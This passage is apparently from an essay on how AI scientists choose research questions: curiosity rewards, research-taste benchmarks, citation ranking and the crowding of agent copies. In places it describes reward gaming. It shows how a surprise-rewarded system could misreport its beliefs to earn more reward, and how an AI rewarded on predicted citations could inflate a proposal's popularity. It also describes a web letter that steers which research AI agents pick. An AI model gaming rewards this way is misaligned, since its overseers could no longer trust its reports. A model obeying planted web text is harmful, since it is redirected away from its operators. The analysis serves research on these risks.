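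This advantage may not last. When the team replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, tree search did no better than always following the best branch. The team suspects that o4-mini proposes fewer duplicates, so a better search method has less to fix. Both models are now well behind the best available.

The team also had more than 500 of the hypotheses rated by three people each. Of the findings that AutoDiscovery reached by maximising Bayesian surprise, 67% surprised the raters. When the team instead asked the language model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and used its answers as the reward, only 11%, 15% and 21% of the findings surprised people. Measuring how far the model's belief moved was evidently a much better way to find results that surprised people than asking the model to judge the hypotheses.

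The raters had a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject, but the team recruited them online, and they typically judged 20 hypotheses in 20 minutes. Some knew little about the subject, though the figure was still 62% among those who knew it well. A bigger problem for curiosity as a rule is that the raters found the hypotheses from all four rewards about equally interesting (73–76%) and equally useful (78–80%). Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. They may be right, and a minute is not long to judge how useful a hypothesis is. But the study gives no evidence that more surprising research is more valuable.

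The best case for its value so far comes from cancer research. Ai2 (2026) reports that a joint team with the American health provider Providence ran AutoDiscovery on The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the most studied cancer datasets. One hypothesis concerned invasive lobular carcinoma, a breast cancer that affects about 48,000 Americans a year. Researchers had long thought that these tumours provoke little immune response, but AutoDiscovery found more immune activity than expected. The team saw the same pattern in separate patient data, and then found T-cells, a type of immune cell, around the tumours in laboratory samples. The finding is a reason to study immunotherapy for this cancer, but it doesn't yet show that the treatment would work. It is also a single success reported by the system's developer, and scientists chose which of the system's findings to follow up.

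### Being surprised by the same thing twice

A scientist who has just learned that richer people in a survey weigh less won't be surprised that richer women do too. AutoDiscovery could still count the second result as a surprise, because it compared every hypothesis with what the language model had believed before the search began. To measure and correct this, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the number of surprises fell by 37%, from about 85 to 53. Experts also judged that earlier findings were informative for 30% of the supposed surprises in neuroscience and 25% of those in social science.

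Correcting the reward alone barely changed the number of real surprises the search found, so the team also had to change how the system picked candidates. The new version skips a hypothesis if earlier findings already change the model's belief by more than 0.2. It also removes near-duplicates and favors candidates that are unlike their 25 nearest predecessors, much as novelty search does. Favoring novelty isn't enough without the check against earlier findings, because the opposite of an unusual hypothesis is also unusual, even though testing the original already answers it. Together, the changes produced 31% more real surprises. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the new version may also skip questions worth revisiting when stronger or conflicting evidence appears.

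In a separate revision in February 2026, the original team replaced the Bayesian formula with the change in average belief as the search reward. A move from 0.1 to 0.9 now counts twice as much as a move from 0.5 to 0.9, whereas measured in bits it counts almost five times as much. The new reward therefore directs the search less strongly toward cases where the model was confidently wrong.

Amayuelas, Schmidhuber and colleagues argue that most AI agents described as curious only sample varied outputs from a fixed model. They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions for what it expects to learn, and keeps what it has learned. In its fullest form, curiosity also requires the agent to choose what to investigate. They count AutoDiscovery among the few systems that choose their next action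 by expected learning, though it keeps its results in the search tree rather than updating the model. It also comes closest to choosing its own questions, but only within datasets that people supply.

Other systems use uncertainty more narrowly. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) describes HypoExplore, which designs neural networks for image recognition. It records hypotheses about why designs work and chooses which uncertain one to test next, but people have already set the goal of better image recognition.

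### Odd facts and deep ones

If only surprise counts, an odd fact about one species of beetle can outrank a law of physics. Schmidhuber instead proposes rewarding compression progress, the number of bits a discovery saves in describing everything the system has observed. Suppose a law like Newton's law of gravity takes 1,000 bits to state and saves ten bits on each of a million observations of falling objects. Its net saving is almost 10 million bits, while the beetle fact might save two or three.

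This handles the beetle example well, and it also explains why Schmidhuber's system would ignore both a dark room and a screen of static, since neither can be compressed any further. But compression progress has the same weakness as the earlier measure of explanatory depth, because somebody still has to choose the data.

That defense is harder to make for information gain. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit on average, however profound the question. A system could instead add up how far a result moves each of its other beliefs, so that a result that changed 1,000 predictions would score higher than a result that changed one. But the ranking would then depend on which beliefs were on the list, and if half of them were about paint, research on paint would tend to score highly.

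Surprising findings are also easy to produce. Agarwal and colleagues wrote an ordinary program that ran simple statistical tests on up to a million subsets of a dataset in under ten minutes. After they removed duplicates, an average of 109 of its findings surprised the language model. They say these findings were often shallow.

### Whose ignorance counts?

Surprise depends on what the system doesn't know. A poorly informed AI scientist would be surprised by things that every specialist knows, and about a third of AutoDiscovery's surprises didn't surprise people. Agarwal and colleagues suggest including the scientific literature when measuring belief, and expect the gap between what surprises the system and what surprises people to shrink as models improve. An AI scientist that knew much more than people might then have the opposite problem, giving itself no reward for checking results that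 it found obvious but that would surprise human scientists.

A system could also earn more reward by staying easy to surprise. AutoDiscovery did this by accident when it failed to learn from its own findings. A system trained to maximise surprise might learn to do this by misreporting its beliefs. Suppose it actually believes a claim with probability 0.5, and a test will move that to either 0.9 or 0.1. If it reports 0.5, it earns 0.53 bits either way. If it instead reports 0.1, as though confident the claim is false, it earns 2.5 bits half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages about 1.3 bits, more than double the reward for reporting honestly.

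Penalising bad predictions is the simplest way to stop a program from staying ignorant so that it can be rewarded for surprise. In Schmidhuber's 1997 system, two programs proposed experiments and bet against each other on the results. The program that was wrong lost its stake to the other, so a program that kept itself ignorant would have lost its bets. Developers can also have beliefs reported by a separate model that isn't rewarded for surprise. Neither defence ensures that the questions are important, since two programs could keep betting on trivial ones.

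### Adding a filter for human interest

Since the curiosity formulas leave out importance, developers can try to add it. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, trains an agent on tasks in simulated worlds. It uses learning progress to find tasks the agent can improve at, and a language model to choose the ones people would probably find interesting. Without the language model, an agent that had learned to collect two pieces of wood could go on to collect three, then four, making progress each time without learning anything people care about.

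The filter's usefulness depends on how well the language model predicts what interests people. In the AutoDiscovery study, when hypotheses were rewarded because the model rated them interesting, 74% of human ratings of the resulting findings were "interesting", compared with 73% when the reward was Bayesian surprise. This is discouraging, although OMNI combines its filter with learning progress, while the study used interest as the whole reward.

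Filters work better when there is good evidence of what people like. Krenn and Champion describe Chef Watson, an IBM system that searched for surprising and pleasant recipes. It measured novelty as Bayesian surprise, and predicted pleasantness from the chemistry of flavours and people's ratings of them. Professional chefs judged many of the recipes to be both new and good. Science has no data as convenient as flavour ratings, and whether AI systems could learn what is scientifically interesting from people's judgements is a separate question.

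### Why does human curiosity work?

Human scientists often follow their curiosity without knowing what use the answer will be, and science has benefited. Krenn and Champion ask why people are curious and how closely artificial curiosity resembles the human kind. They note that agents rewarded only for curiosity can learn to play many video games without seeing the score. One likely reason is that game designers show new scenes to players who succeed, so an agent that seeks novelty also tends to make progress, but nature was not designed to link the two.

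Human curiosity may be an efficient way to learn. *The Curious U* proposes that people's curiosity about a task is proportional to how fast they are improving at it. Choosing tasks this way takes little computation and, under specific assumptions, is the best possible strategy for gaining knowledge. Schmidhuber also assumes that a better explanation of the past helps with later tasks. That is reasonable for a child, who learns about the objects and people it will deal with for the rest of its life, but less obviously true for an AI scientist that can choose among millions of datasets, most of which nobody will ever need.

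People also have other motives that limit their curiosity. Krenn and Champion mention competition and the knowledge that life is short, and ask whether a limited lifespan would motivate machines too. A scientist with 40 working years has a reason not to spend ten of them studying paint. Teachers, colleagues and funders have also usually steered scientists towards a field long before they choose a particular question within it out of curiosity.

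AutoDiscovery's breast cancer finding came about in a similar way. People had collected the tumour data to help treat cancer, and the team chose the dataset for the same reason. The team then used surprise only to choose between questions about cancer, and almost any good answer to those might help somebody. The same formula would have worked just as readily on data with no bearing on human health.

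## Can AI systems learn from people which questions matter?

People chose the cancer data that AutoDiscovery searched. Scientists have left a long record of such choices, and an AI scientist could try to learn research taste from it, meaning the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing before the results are known. Scientists list open problems, cite some papers far more than others, and compare proposals in review. Developers can turn each of these into a rule for choosing research.

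### Lists of open problems

An AI scientist with a ranked list of problems can take the highest one that it has a reasonable chance of solving. Mathematicians have used lists of problems since at least 1900, when David Hilbert drew up 23 for the new century. Such a list reflects a lot of judgement, because a problem usually becomes famous only after many people have run into it and failed to solve it.

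AI systems have started to use up this stock. In *No. 027*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, Torres (2026) reports that in September 2026 nine researchers, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, announced a group to advise OpenAI on releasing a large number of significant mathematical results from an internal model.

Mathematicians won't run out of questions, since after solving the famous problems an AI scientist could move on to less famous ones. It could rank them by how many papers mention them, but that ranking becomes less informative further down. A problem that 500 papers mention has probably held up work in several areas, while the difference between three mentions and two may be due to chance. New problems also need years to collect mentions, so if AI systems solve most conjectures within weeks of someone stating them, the count won't show which ones mattered.

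Expert readers are also scarce. Torres reports that submissions of mathematics papers to the main preprint server rose by about 79% in the year to August 2026, while the supply of expert referees stayed the same.

What people learn from failed attempts to solve a famous problem can be more valuable than its answer. Few people have a use for Fermat's last theorem, but attempts to prove it helped to create algebraic number theory. If an AI system settles a problem with a counterexample, mathematicians may get the answer without learning much else.

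In September 2026, Samuel Rodriques of the AI research organisations FutureHouse and Edison Scientific published a list of twelve "Millennium Problems" for biology, named after the seven mathematics problems that carry million-dollar prizes. According to Torres, Rodriques chose only problems whose answers a standard laboratory can check within days to weeks, and excluded anything without a clear endpoint. These criteria make sense for a test of AI systems, but a research agenda based on them would leave out questions that take decades to answer, such as whether a drug taken at 50 prevents dementia at 80.

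### The pull of what can be measured

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that AI pulls science as a whole towards problems like these. They call this the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary who relied heavily on statistics during the Vietnam War. In this fallacy, people first measure whatever is easy to measure, then disregard the rest, then presume it is unimportant, and finally deny that it exists. Machine learning encourages the first step because it needs numerical scores and usually a lot of data.

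Their main example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in batteries. An AI system called MatterGen can propose materials with almost any property, but a scientist has to specify which one. How well a material conducts ions is easy to score, but the real obstacle might be that the material reacts with other parts of the battery, or that no factory can make it in bulk. If most teams optimise conductivity anyway, an AI scientist that learns from their papers will learn that conductivity is what matters.

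Bisht and colleagues think this bias comes from how developers train and use current systems, so they don't expect larger models to remove it. Part of their evidence is that scientists who use AI study a narrower range of topics, but that narrowing could have other causes. The range of what researchers can measure also changes, because AI systems can now extract data from images and interviews that researchers once had to go through one by one. That wouldn't speed up the dementia trial, though.

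### Learning from citations

Citations cover every field, including those that have no lists. In 2023 the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues ran a competition to predict the future of AI research from a network of concepts. Competing systems had to predict which unconnected concepts, such as a type of neural network and a task it might perform, would later become connected. Xuemei Gu and Krenn then built a system to predict which pairs of concepts that no paper had yet studied together would be highly cited. An AI scientist could score every unexplored pair this way and start with the highest.

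The philosopher Donal Khosrowi, in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, examines systems of this kind. He separates execution, such as finding the structure of a protein that people already want to understand, from agenda-setting, which includes deciding what to look for. AI has had its great successes in execution, where people had fixed the goal and knew what kind of result they wanted. Khosrowi asks four questions about extending its role:

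- Can these systems guide discovery successfully, and how would anyone tell?
- Which standards and values do they apply, and are those the right ones?
- Can they help to produce anything genuinely new?
- How can they take account of social, moral and political values?

The second question is already a problem for citations. Researchers, funders and journals decide which work gets published, so a model trained on published papers also learns any biases in those decisions. Many failed experiments are never published. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed attempts to make a family of crystals chose better conditions than experienced chemists did. Publishing more failures would therefore help AI scientists, though mainly by teaching them which experiments work rather than which questions matter.

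An accurate forecast of what scientists will study can also be poor advice for an AI scientist, because studying a pair of concepts that people were about to study anyway only saves some time. Khosrowi suggests that researchers may gain more from hearing about promising work that few people are likely to do. In 2023, Jamshid Sourati and James Evans built a system that looks for such work in materials science and medicine. It uses records of who has studied what, and with whom, to find hypotheses that researchers are unlikely to think of. But people still chose which properties the system looks for, such as whether a compound binds to a target.

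Citations would probably also have undervalued some of the most important discoveries at first. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that crystallographers considered impossible. Other scientists were hostile for several years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation.

### What happens when citations become the goal

A measure can be a fair guide to merit until somebody starts optimising it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a proposal's predicted citations are the sum of its merit and its popularity, which vary independently along bell curves. Popularity here means anything that attracts citations without making the research better, such as a fashionable topic. If an AI scientist picks the proposal with the highest prediction, then on average

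merit of the pick = m ÷ √(1 + s²)

Here m is how many standard deviations the highest score in a batch usually lies above the average, about 3.2 for 1,000 proposals and 4.9 for a million. And s is how widely popularity varies compared with merit.

| Variation in popularity compared with merit (s) | Merit of the best-scoring of 1,000 | Merit of the best-scoring of a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 4.9 |
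| Equal | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Three times as wide | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Ten times as wide | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Citations still work well when popularity and merit vary equally. But if developers reward an AI system for predicted citations, it may learn that changing a proposal's popularity is easier than improving its merit. It could write a fashionable version of every idea. If this made popularity vary three times as widely as merit, the best-scoring of a million proposals would have less merit than the best-scoring of 1,000 did when the two varied equally.

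The predictions can also change what they predict, which Khosrowi calls performativity. Suppose two topics are equally important, but a model rates the first slightly higher, so 90 of 100 AI scientists work on it and ten work on the second. Each writes one paper that cites ten earlier papers on its topic. The first topic then gets 900 citations and the second 100. The forecast looks accurate, and the next model, trained on these figures, will learn that the first topic is nine times as important.

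### Asking experts to compare proposals

Developers could avoid citations by asking experts which of two proposals is better. To turn the answers into a ranking, statisticians often give each proposal a score and assume that

chance that experts prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

They then find the scores that best fit the answers. If experts prefer A to B three times in four, and B to C three times in four, the formula implies they would prefer A to C nine times in ten. A model can then learn to predict the scores from the text, so it can rank proposals no expert has read.

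Gu and Krenn's system, SciMuse, generated 4,400 research ideas, and 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting they were. Nearly a quarter of the ideas scored at least four out of five. Gu and Krenn then trained two systems to predict the ratings, and suggested that national funding agencies might find such methods valuable.

The most careful test of whether models share experts' preferences comes from AI safety. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) started with 93 proposals written by people. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have motivated them, added some questions of their own, and used the model to write three new proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four judging each set independently before discussing it in pairs and revising their scores.

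At first, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences held with strong confidence. The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. For the 92 pairs that remained, Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

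The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The others all scored within the range that guessing could produce, with the lowest at about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, though they were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little. But there is no sign that better models are acquiring this kind of taste automatically.

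Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies it did very badly on the other 18. When the team hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

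A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, so it is fair to object to treating their answers as the truth about which research is best. The objection does less to explain the models' errors, because the models only had to predict those answers, which other people working just as quickly could usually match.

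### Choosing a question and answering it

AI systems do much better when somebody else has chosen the question. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine-learning problems and let them design one experiment after another, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. It compared each model with the best attempt at each problem by 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.15 to 4.37 times that of the experts. The problems had numerical scores and quick feedback, so the result shows skill at designing experiments rather than at choosing what to study.

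*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) left more of the choice to the AI. Six models each read seven recent papers on language technology, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Other AI agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results. They considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. A model's first choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. Judging by other models' assessments, the models could produce worthwhile ideas but added little by ranking them.

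In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged AI research proposals against what human researchers later chose to work on. They gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched each other. The models often found the same problems as people but rarely the same approaches. Neither giving the models more information about the field nor collecting up to 17 times as many proposals came close to closing the gap.

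Matching human papers is an odd test of taste, since a brilliant proposal might match none of them. Zhong and colleagues therefore had experts review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so most of them were probably not overlooked opportunities. The experts thought AI proposals trailed human papers most in their chances of success and least in presentation.

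Good taste also includes knowing when to persist, because even a perfect list of questions is of little use to a system that drops good ones after one bad test. In mid-2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the main questions behind two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, 2026). The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but abandoned them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. The study covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

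### One researcher's taste

Developers can also try to store a single person's taste. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built an AI scientist that trains simulated four-legged robots to walk around obstacles. At four points in each experiment, including the choice of what to test, it consults kkanbu, a map of one researcher's opinions, values and habits of reasoning. The team ran the AI scientist on eleven lines of research with kkanbu, then again without it.

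Both versions disproved about three quarters of their own hypotheses, and the version without kkanbu trained the best controller. But only the version with kkanbu explored ways for a robot to adapt during use without more training. It also carried lessons from one line of research to another, while the other version kept rediscovering them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that kkanbu changed the direction of the research but not its score. Each version was run only once, so some of the difference may be luck. The benchmark also measures only how well robots reach their goals, not whether the new direction was more worth exploring.

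### What fresh comparisons can repair

Developers can use new human judgements to detect when an AI scientist has started to exploit its scoring model. Suppose experts prefer the AI's top picks to random proposals 90% of the time at first, but only 55% of the time a year later, while the picks' scores keep rising. The developers then know that the scores no longer track what experts value, and can retrain the scoring model on the new comparisons.

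More judges can also reduce random error, as in grant review. If one proposal in each pair is better and researchers make independent mistakes, the 53% agreement in TASTE implies that each researcher is right about 62% of the time. A majority of nine would then be right about 78% of the time. But the schedule in TASTE adds up to about 90 hours of researchers' time for 92 usable pairs, so experts could check only a tiny fraction of what thousands of AI scientists might propose.

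Shared mistakes would remain. Nine crystallographers in 1982 would probably have rejected Shechtman's result more confidently than one would have. Experts also judge proposals before anyone knows the outcome. Kanke describes research in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than human ones, but that advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. An AI system trained on quick comparisons might learn to write proposals that look good in a ten-minute reading, and AI proposals already come closest to human work in their presentation.

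Models can't yet replace experts as a check on weak ideas. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals rebuilt from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. Kanke reports that language models asked to judge the soundness of proposals were strongly biased towards approving them.

Better-trained judges would not settle Khosrowi's question about whose standards to use. The ten researchers in TASTE could compare two AI safety proposals because they knew the field and broadly shared its aims. Their training does not help them decide whether a safety proposal matters more than a catalogue of beetles, and a model that learned from their answers would have no better basis.

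## Why do AI researchers crowd onto the same questions, and what spreads them out?

If a laboratory runs a thousand copies of an AI scientist and each picks the question it rates highest, most of them may pick the same one, even if the AI has excellent taste. The thousandth attempt at that question will usually add much less than a first attempt at another. Human scientists crowd too, but they differ in training, equipment and ambition, which tends to spread them across different questions.

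### Scientists with AI tools

The largest dataset on crowding concerns people who use AI in their research. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise AI-assisted papers from their titles and abstracts, and checked its results against experts' labels. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, 0.75% of the total.

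To measure how wide a range of topics a set of papers covers, the team used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They compared the "diameter" of random batches of papers that used AI with that of random batches that didn't. The typical diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

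How much researchers used AI had almost no connection with their topic's popularity, influence or priority among funders. The availability of data seemed to matter far more, which fits Bisht and colleagues' worry that AI draws scientists towards what they can easily measure.

Individual scientists have good reason to go along with this. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, though unmeasured differences in ambition or resources could explain part of it. So a scientist may gain by moving to a topic with plenty of data, even if science would gain more from some scientists staying on topics with less.

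A 4.63% difference is fairly small, and since AI papers made up under 1% of the total, it can't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Also, people chose all of these topics. Most of the AI in the dataset was older machine learning, which needs a lot of data. An AI scientist that can read a few papers and design its own experiment might not have the same bias.

### Ideas from AI systems themselves

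A 2026 study tested what AI systems propose when they choose research directions. The researchers picked 155 research areas in 12 fields, gave the systems the titles and abstracts of five related papers at a time, and asked them to propose something new. They combined five language models with five agent designs, from a single prompt to a simulated team that generates, criticises and ranks hypotheses. They then compared the resulting 219,655 usable ideas with human papers.

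In every field except mathematics, the AI ideas were more alike than human papers from the same area. On one measure, their average distance from the centre of their area was 0.340, against 0.362 for human papers. They were also closer to the five starting papers than later human papers citing those five were. The AI ideas covered fewer of the most common keywords in each field's papers from the following year than the human papers did. The gap ranged from 4 percentage points in economics to 14 in medicine.

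About 90% of the ideas included a method that didn't appear in the starting papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new question. In one example, the researchers gave the same five papers on neural networks for graphs to all five agent designs, running on the same model. The resulting ideas had names such as PolyWalker, PolyWalk-LR and PolyDiff-GNN, and all five reused the random walks or polynomial techniques in the papers.

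The study also estimated impact from the citations of the 20 most similar earlier papers, and the AI ideas scored 21% lower. This is weak evidence, because the same method predicts the citations of real papers poorly (a correlation of about 0.16).

Four of the models were modest-sized open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Hermes 4 14B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 35B). The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, provided only about 1% of the ideas, all based on papers from a single year. It matched human papers on the impact score, but its ideas clustered more tightly than any other model's. This is a reason to doubt that ideas will spread out on their own as models improve, though all five models are now well behind the best.

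The set-up probably also favoured cautious ideas. Some of the prompts asked for simple experiments or ones a university laboratory could afford, and five abstracts are a much narrower starting point than a human author's years of reading.

### Do agents do better on familiar ground?

AI systems might stay in crowded areas because they do their best work there. Zampa (2026) tested this idea in *Following the Crowd*, using papers from a University of Zurich project in which AI agents write complete studies of economic policy. An AI judge compares pairs of papers, some of them human papers from leading journals, and the results give each paper an Elo rating, as in chess.

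Zampa located each abstract among 1.67 million others in economics and measured how crowded its surroundings were:

crowding = average of e^((similarity − 1) ÷ τ) over the 100 most similar abstracts

Similarity is 1 for a perfect match, and τ (tau) sets how quickly a paper's weight falls as its similarity decreases. If τ is 0.1, a paper with a similarity of 0.9 counts as 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.7 counts as 0.05.

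Among 928 AI papers, each additional standard deviation of crowding was associated with 45 more Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, a paper with that advantage would win about 56% of matches against an otherwise equal paper. Among the 41 human papers, the same increase was associated with only 11 more points.

Zampa thinks the contrast suggests that agents write better papers on well-covered topics. If the AI judge were simply biased toward familiar topics, it should have rated familiar human papers higher too. But that bias is hard to rule out with so few human papers, because the plausible range for the human figure runs from −34 to 56 points, which includes the 45 points found for AI papers. A second, more cautious rating did show a statistically significant difference between the two groups.

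If developers trained agents to win such tournaments, the agents would probably learn to crowd onto well-covered topics, whether those topics led to better papers or only to better scores.

### Twelve weeks with 936 agents

In November 2026, a team led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints, published *A Society of AI Scientists*. Maier (2026) describes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* how 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People provided the topics, hardware and budgets. The agents, about two thirds of which used Claude models, wrote 936 studies, posted them to a shared server and reviewed each other's work.

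Their largest line of research was continual learning, which concerns how an AI system can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The team compared the agents' 125 main studies of it with 166 papers that major conferences had accepted:

| | Human papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 76% | 11% |

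Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a fault in a test system the agents had built themselves. But conferences had already selected the human papers, partly for novelty, and the agents' studies had gone through no such selection. A fairer comparison matched 202 agent papers with ordinary human preprints from the same months. Two AI judges rated the human papers only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale, and the agent papers about two points higher for rigour. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

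The study also shows that incentives can change what agents work on and report. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. In separate controlled trials, though, agents that could see each other's scores gathered around an early leader instead of exploring.

### One favourite, many copies

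The simplest explanation for crowding is that copies of a model have the same preferences. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, a small experiment from November 2026, forty new copies of one Claude model each picked a number from 1 to 100, and all forty picked 37.

When the experimenters instead asked for a number that few of the other copies would choose, most of the copies looked for something random to base their answer on. Eighteen of the forty chose 60 because the system had shown every copy the same session identifier, and they had used it as their source of randomness. After the experimenters explained that the identifier was shared, the copies avoided the obvious answers but clustered again, this time at 58 and 86. They spread out about as well as random draws would only when each copy had its own source of randomness, such as a private token or a computer command.

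Picking a number is much simpler than picking a research direction, but the same problem could arise. If every copy expects the others to take the most obvious question and so moves to the next most obvious, they will all end up working on that one. Agents that reason in the same way from the same information won't spread out by reasoning more carefully, so something has to differ between them.

### Dividing four agents between two methods

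Philip Kitcher's "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990) explains why a community of scientists should often put some effort into a less promising method. Suppose four agents are trying to solve a problem, and can use method A or method B. There is a 60% chance that A can work at all, and a 40% chance that B can. If a method can work, each agent using it has an independent 50% chance of getting it to work. With n agents on a method,

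chance of success with A = 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

chance of success with B = 0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

The chance that at least one method succeeds is then:

| Agents on A | Agents on B | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 56.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 62.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 61.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 54.5% |
| 0 | 4 | 37.5% |

An agent that considers only which method is more likely to work will choose A. If all four choose A, they have a 56% chance of solving the problem. Moving one of them to B raises that chance to 62%, because the fourth agent on A adds less than the first agent on B.

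Kitcher argued that scientists who want credit may divide themselves among methods better than scientists who care only about the truth. Suppose the agents on a successful method share the credit equally. With all four on A, each has an expected share of 0.14. An agent that moves to B can expect 0.20, so one moves. The three still on A then expect 0.175 each, and none gains by following, since two agents on B would expect only 0.15 each. They reach the best division without aiming for it. This won't always happen, because the agents respond to their average share of the credit, while the best division depends on what one more agent adds.

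Copies of an AI scientist may have no such rivalry. If their developers reward each copy for picking the most promising method, the fourth copy has no incentive to choose B. Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, which strengthens the case for dividing them. In the extreme case, four copies working on A achieve no more than one, so putting them all on A gives a 30% chance of success. Splitting them between the methods gives 44%, a gain of 14 percentage points instead of about 6.

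Someone who controls all four agents can assign three to A and one to B. Without a coordinator, each agent could choose at random, with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. The average chance of success is then about 59%. This is better than the 56% when all four choose the same favourite, but worse than the planned division, partly because all four sometimes end up on B. Even the best odds, about 70% for A and 30% for B, give just under 60%.

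### Choosing projects by weighted draw

The research group Averroes Labs has tried random choice with AI agents. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports that the group let 120 agents choose their own AI safety projects. Two agents picked the same project about as often as if all 120 had chosen evenly among some 60 projects. With a weighted random draw, matches were as rare as if the agents had chosen evenly among about 890 projects.

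The second figure can exceed the number of agents because it reflects how rarely two agents choose the same project, not how many projects the agents took up. If agents choose randomly and evenly among N projects, any two will pick the same one with probability 1/N. Since 120 agents form 7,140 pairs, about 119 pairs would match with 60 projects, and about eight with 890. The agents would cover about 52 different projects in the first case and about 112 in the second.

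To draw a research question, an agent first divides its field into five to ten options, lists two or three example projects under each, and weights each option by how much promising work it contains. A random number generator then picks an option according to the weights. The agent divides that option into narrower ones and draws again until it reaches a single question it could start to test.

Several small random draws can spread agents across different projects. If two agents draw from identical lists of eight equally weighted options at each of three stages, they will pick the same project once in 512 attempts on average. The randomness is essential, because agents that listed the options and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents given no help.

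Averroes Labs couldn't measure how much value is lost when the draw sends an agent to a project that the agent rates below its first choice. As a rough estimate from the 52 and 112 projects, if a second attempt at a project were worth nothing, the draw would be worthwhile as long as the projects it picked were on average worth more than about 46% as much as the favourites. Second attempts are usually worth something, so the real threshold is higher. A field with one outstanding question and many poor ones might be worse off with the draw.

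The draw also can't pick a project that no agent lists, and copies of one model may all overlook the same idea. Funding lotteries for research grants have a similar limit, since they can't pick a proposal that fails the quality threshold.

Fantl's group has published the method as a letter to AI agents that search the web for advice on choosing a project. The letter recommends a random draw only to agents free to choose their own direction. The group tested about 50 versions on some 5,300 agents and found that the title mattered most. When the group changed the title from an instruction to draw a project at random to one about how to pick a good project, the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the method rose from 4 in 20 to 15 in 16. Agents skipped the letter when it was worded as an order. OpenAI agents reviewing literature never opened it in 221 attempts.

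A letter is therefore an unreliable way to spread agents out, and operators would do better to build a random draw into their systems. The experiment also shows how easily a web page can influence what AI scientists study, and somebody could just as well use one to get more work done on a favourite topic.

### Mavericks and followers

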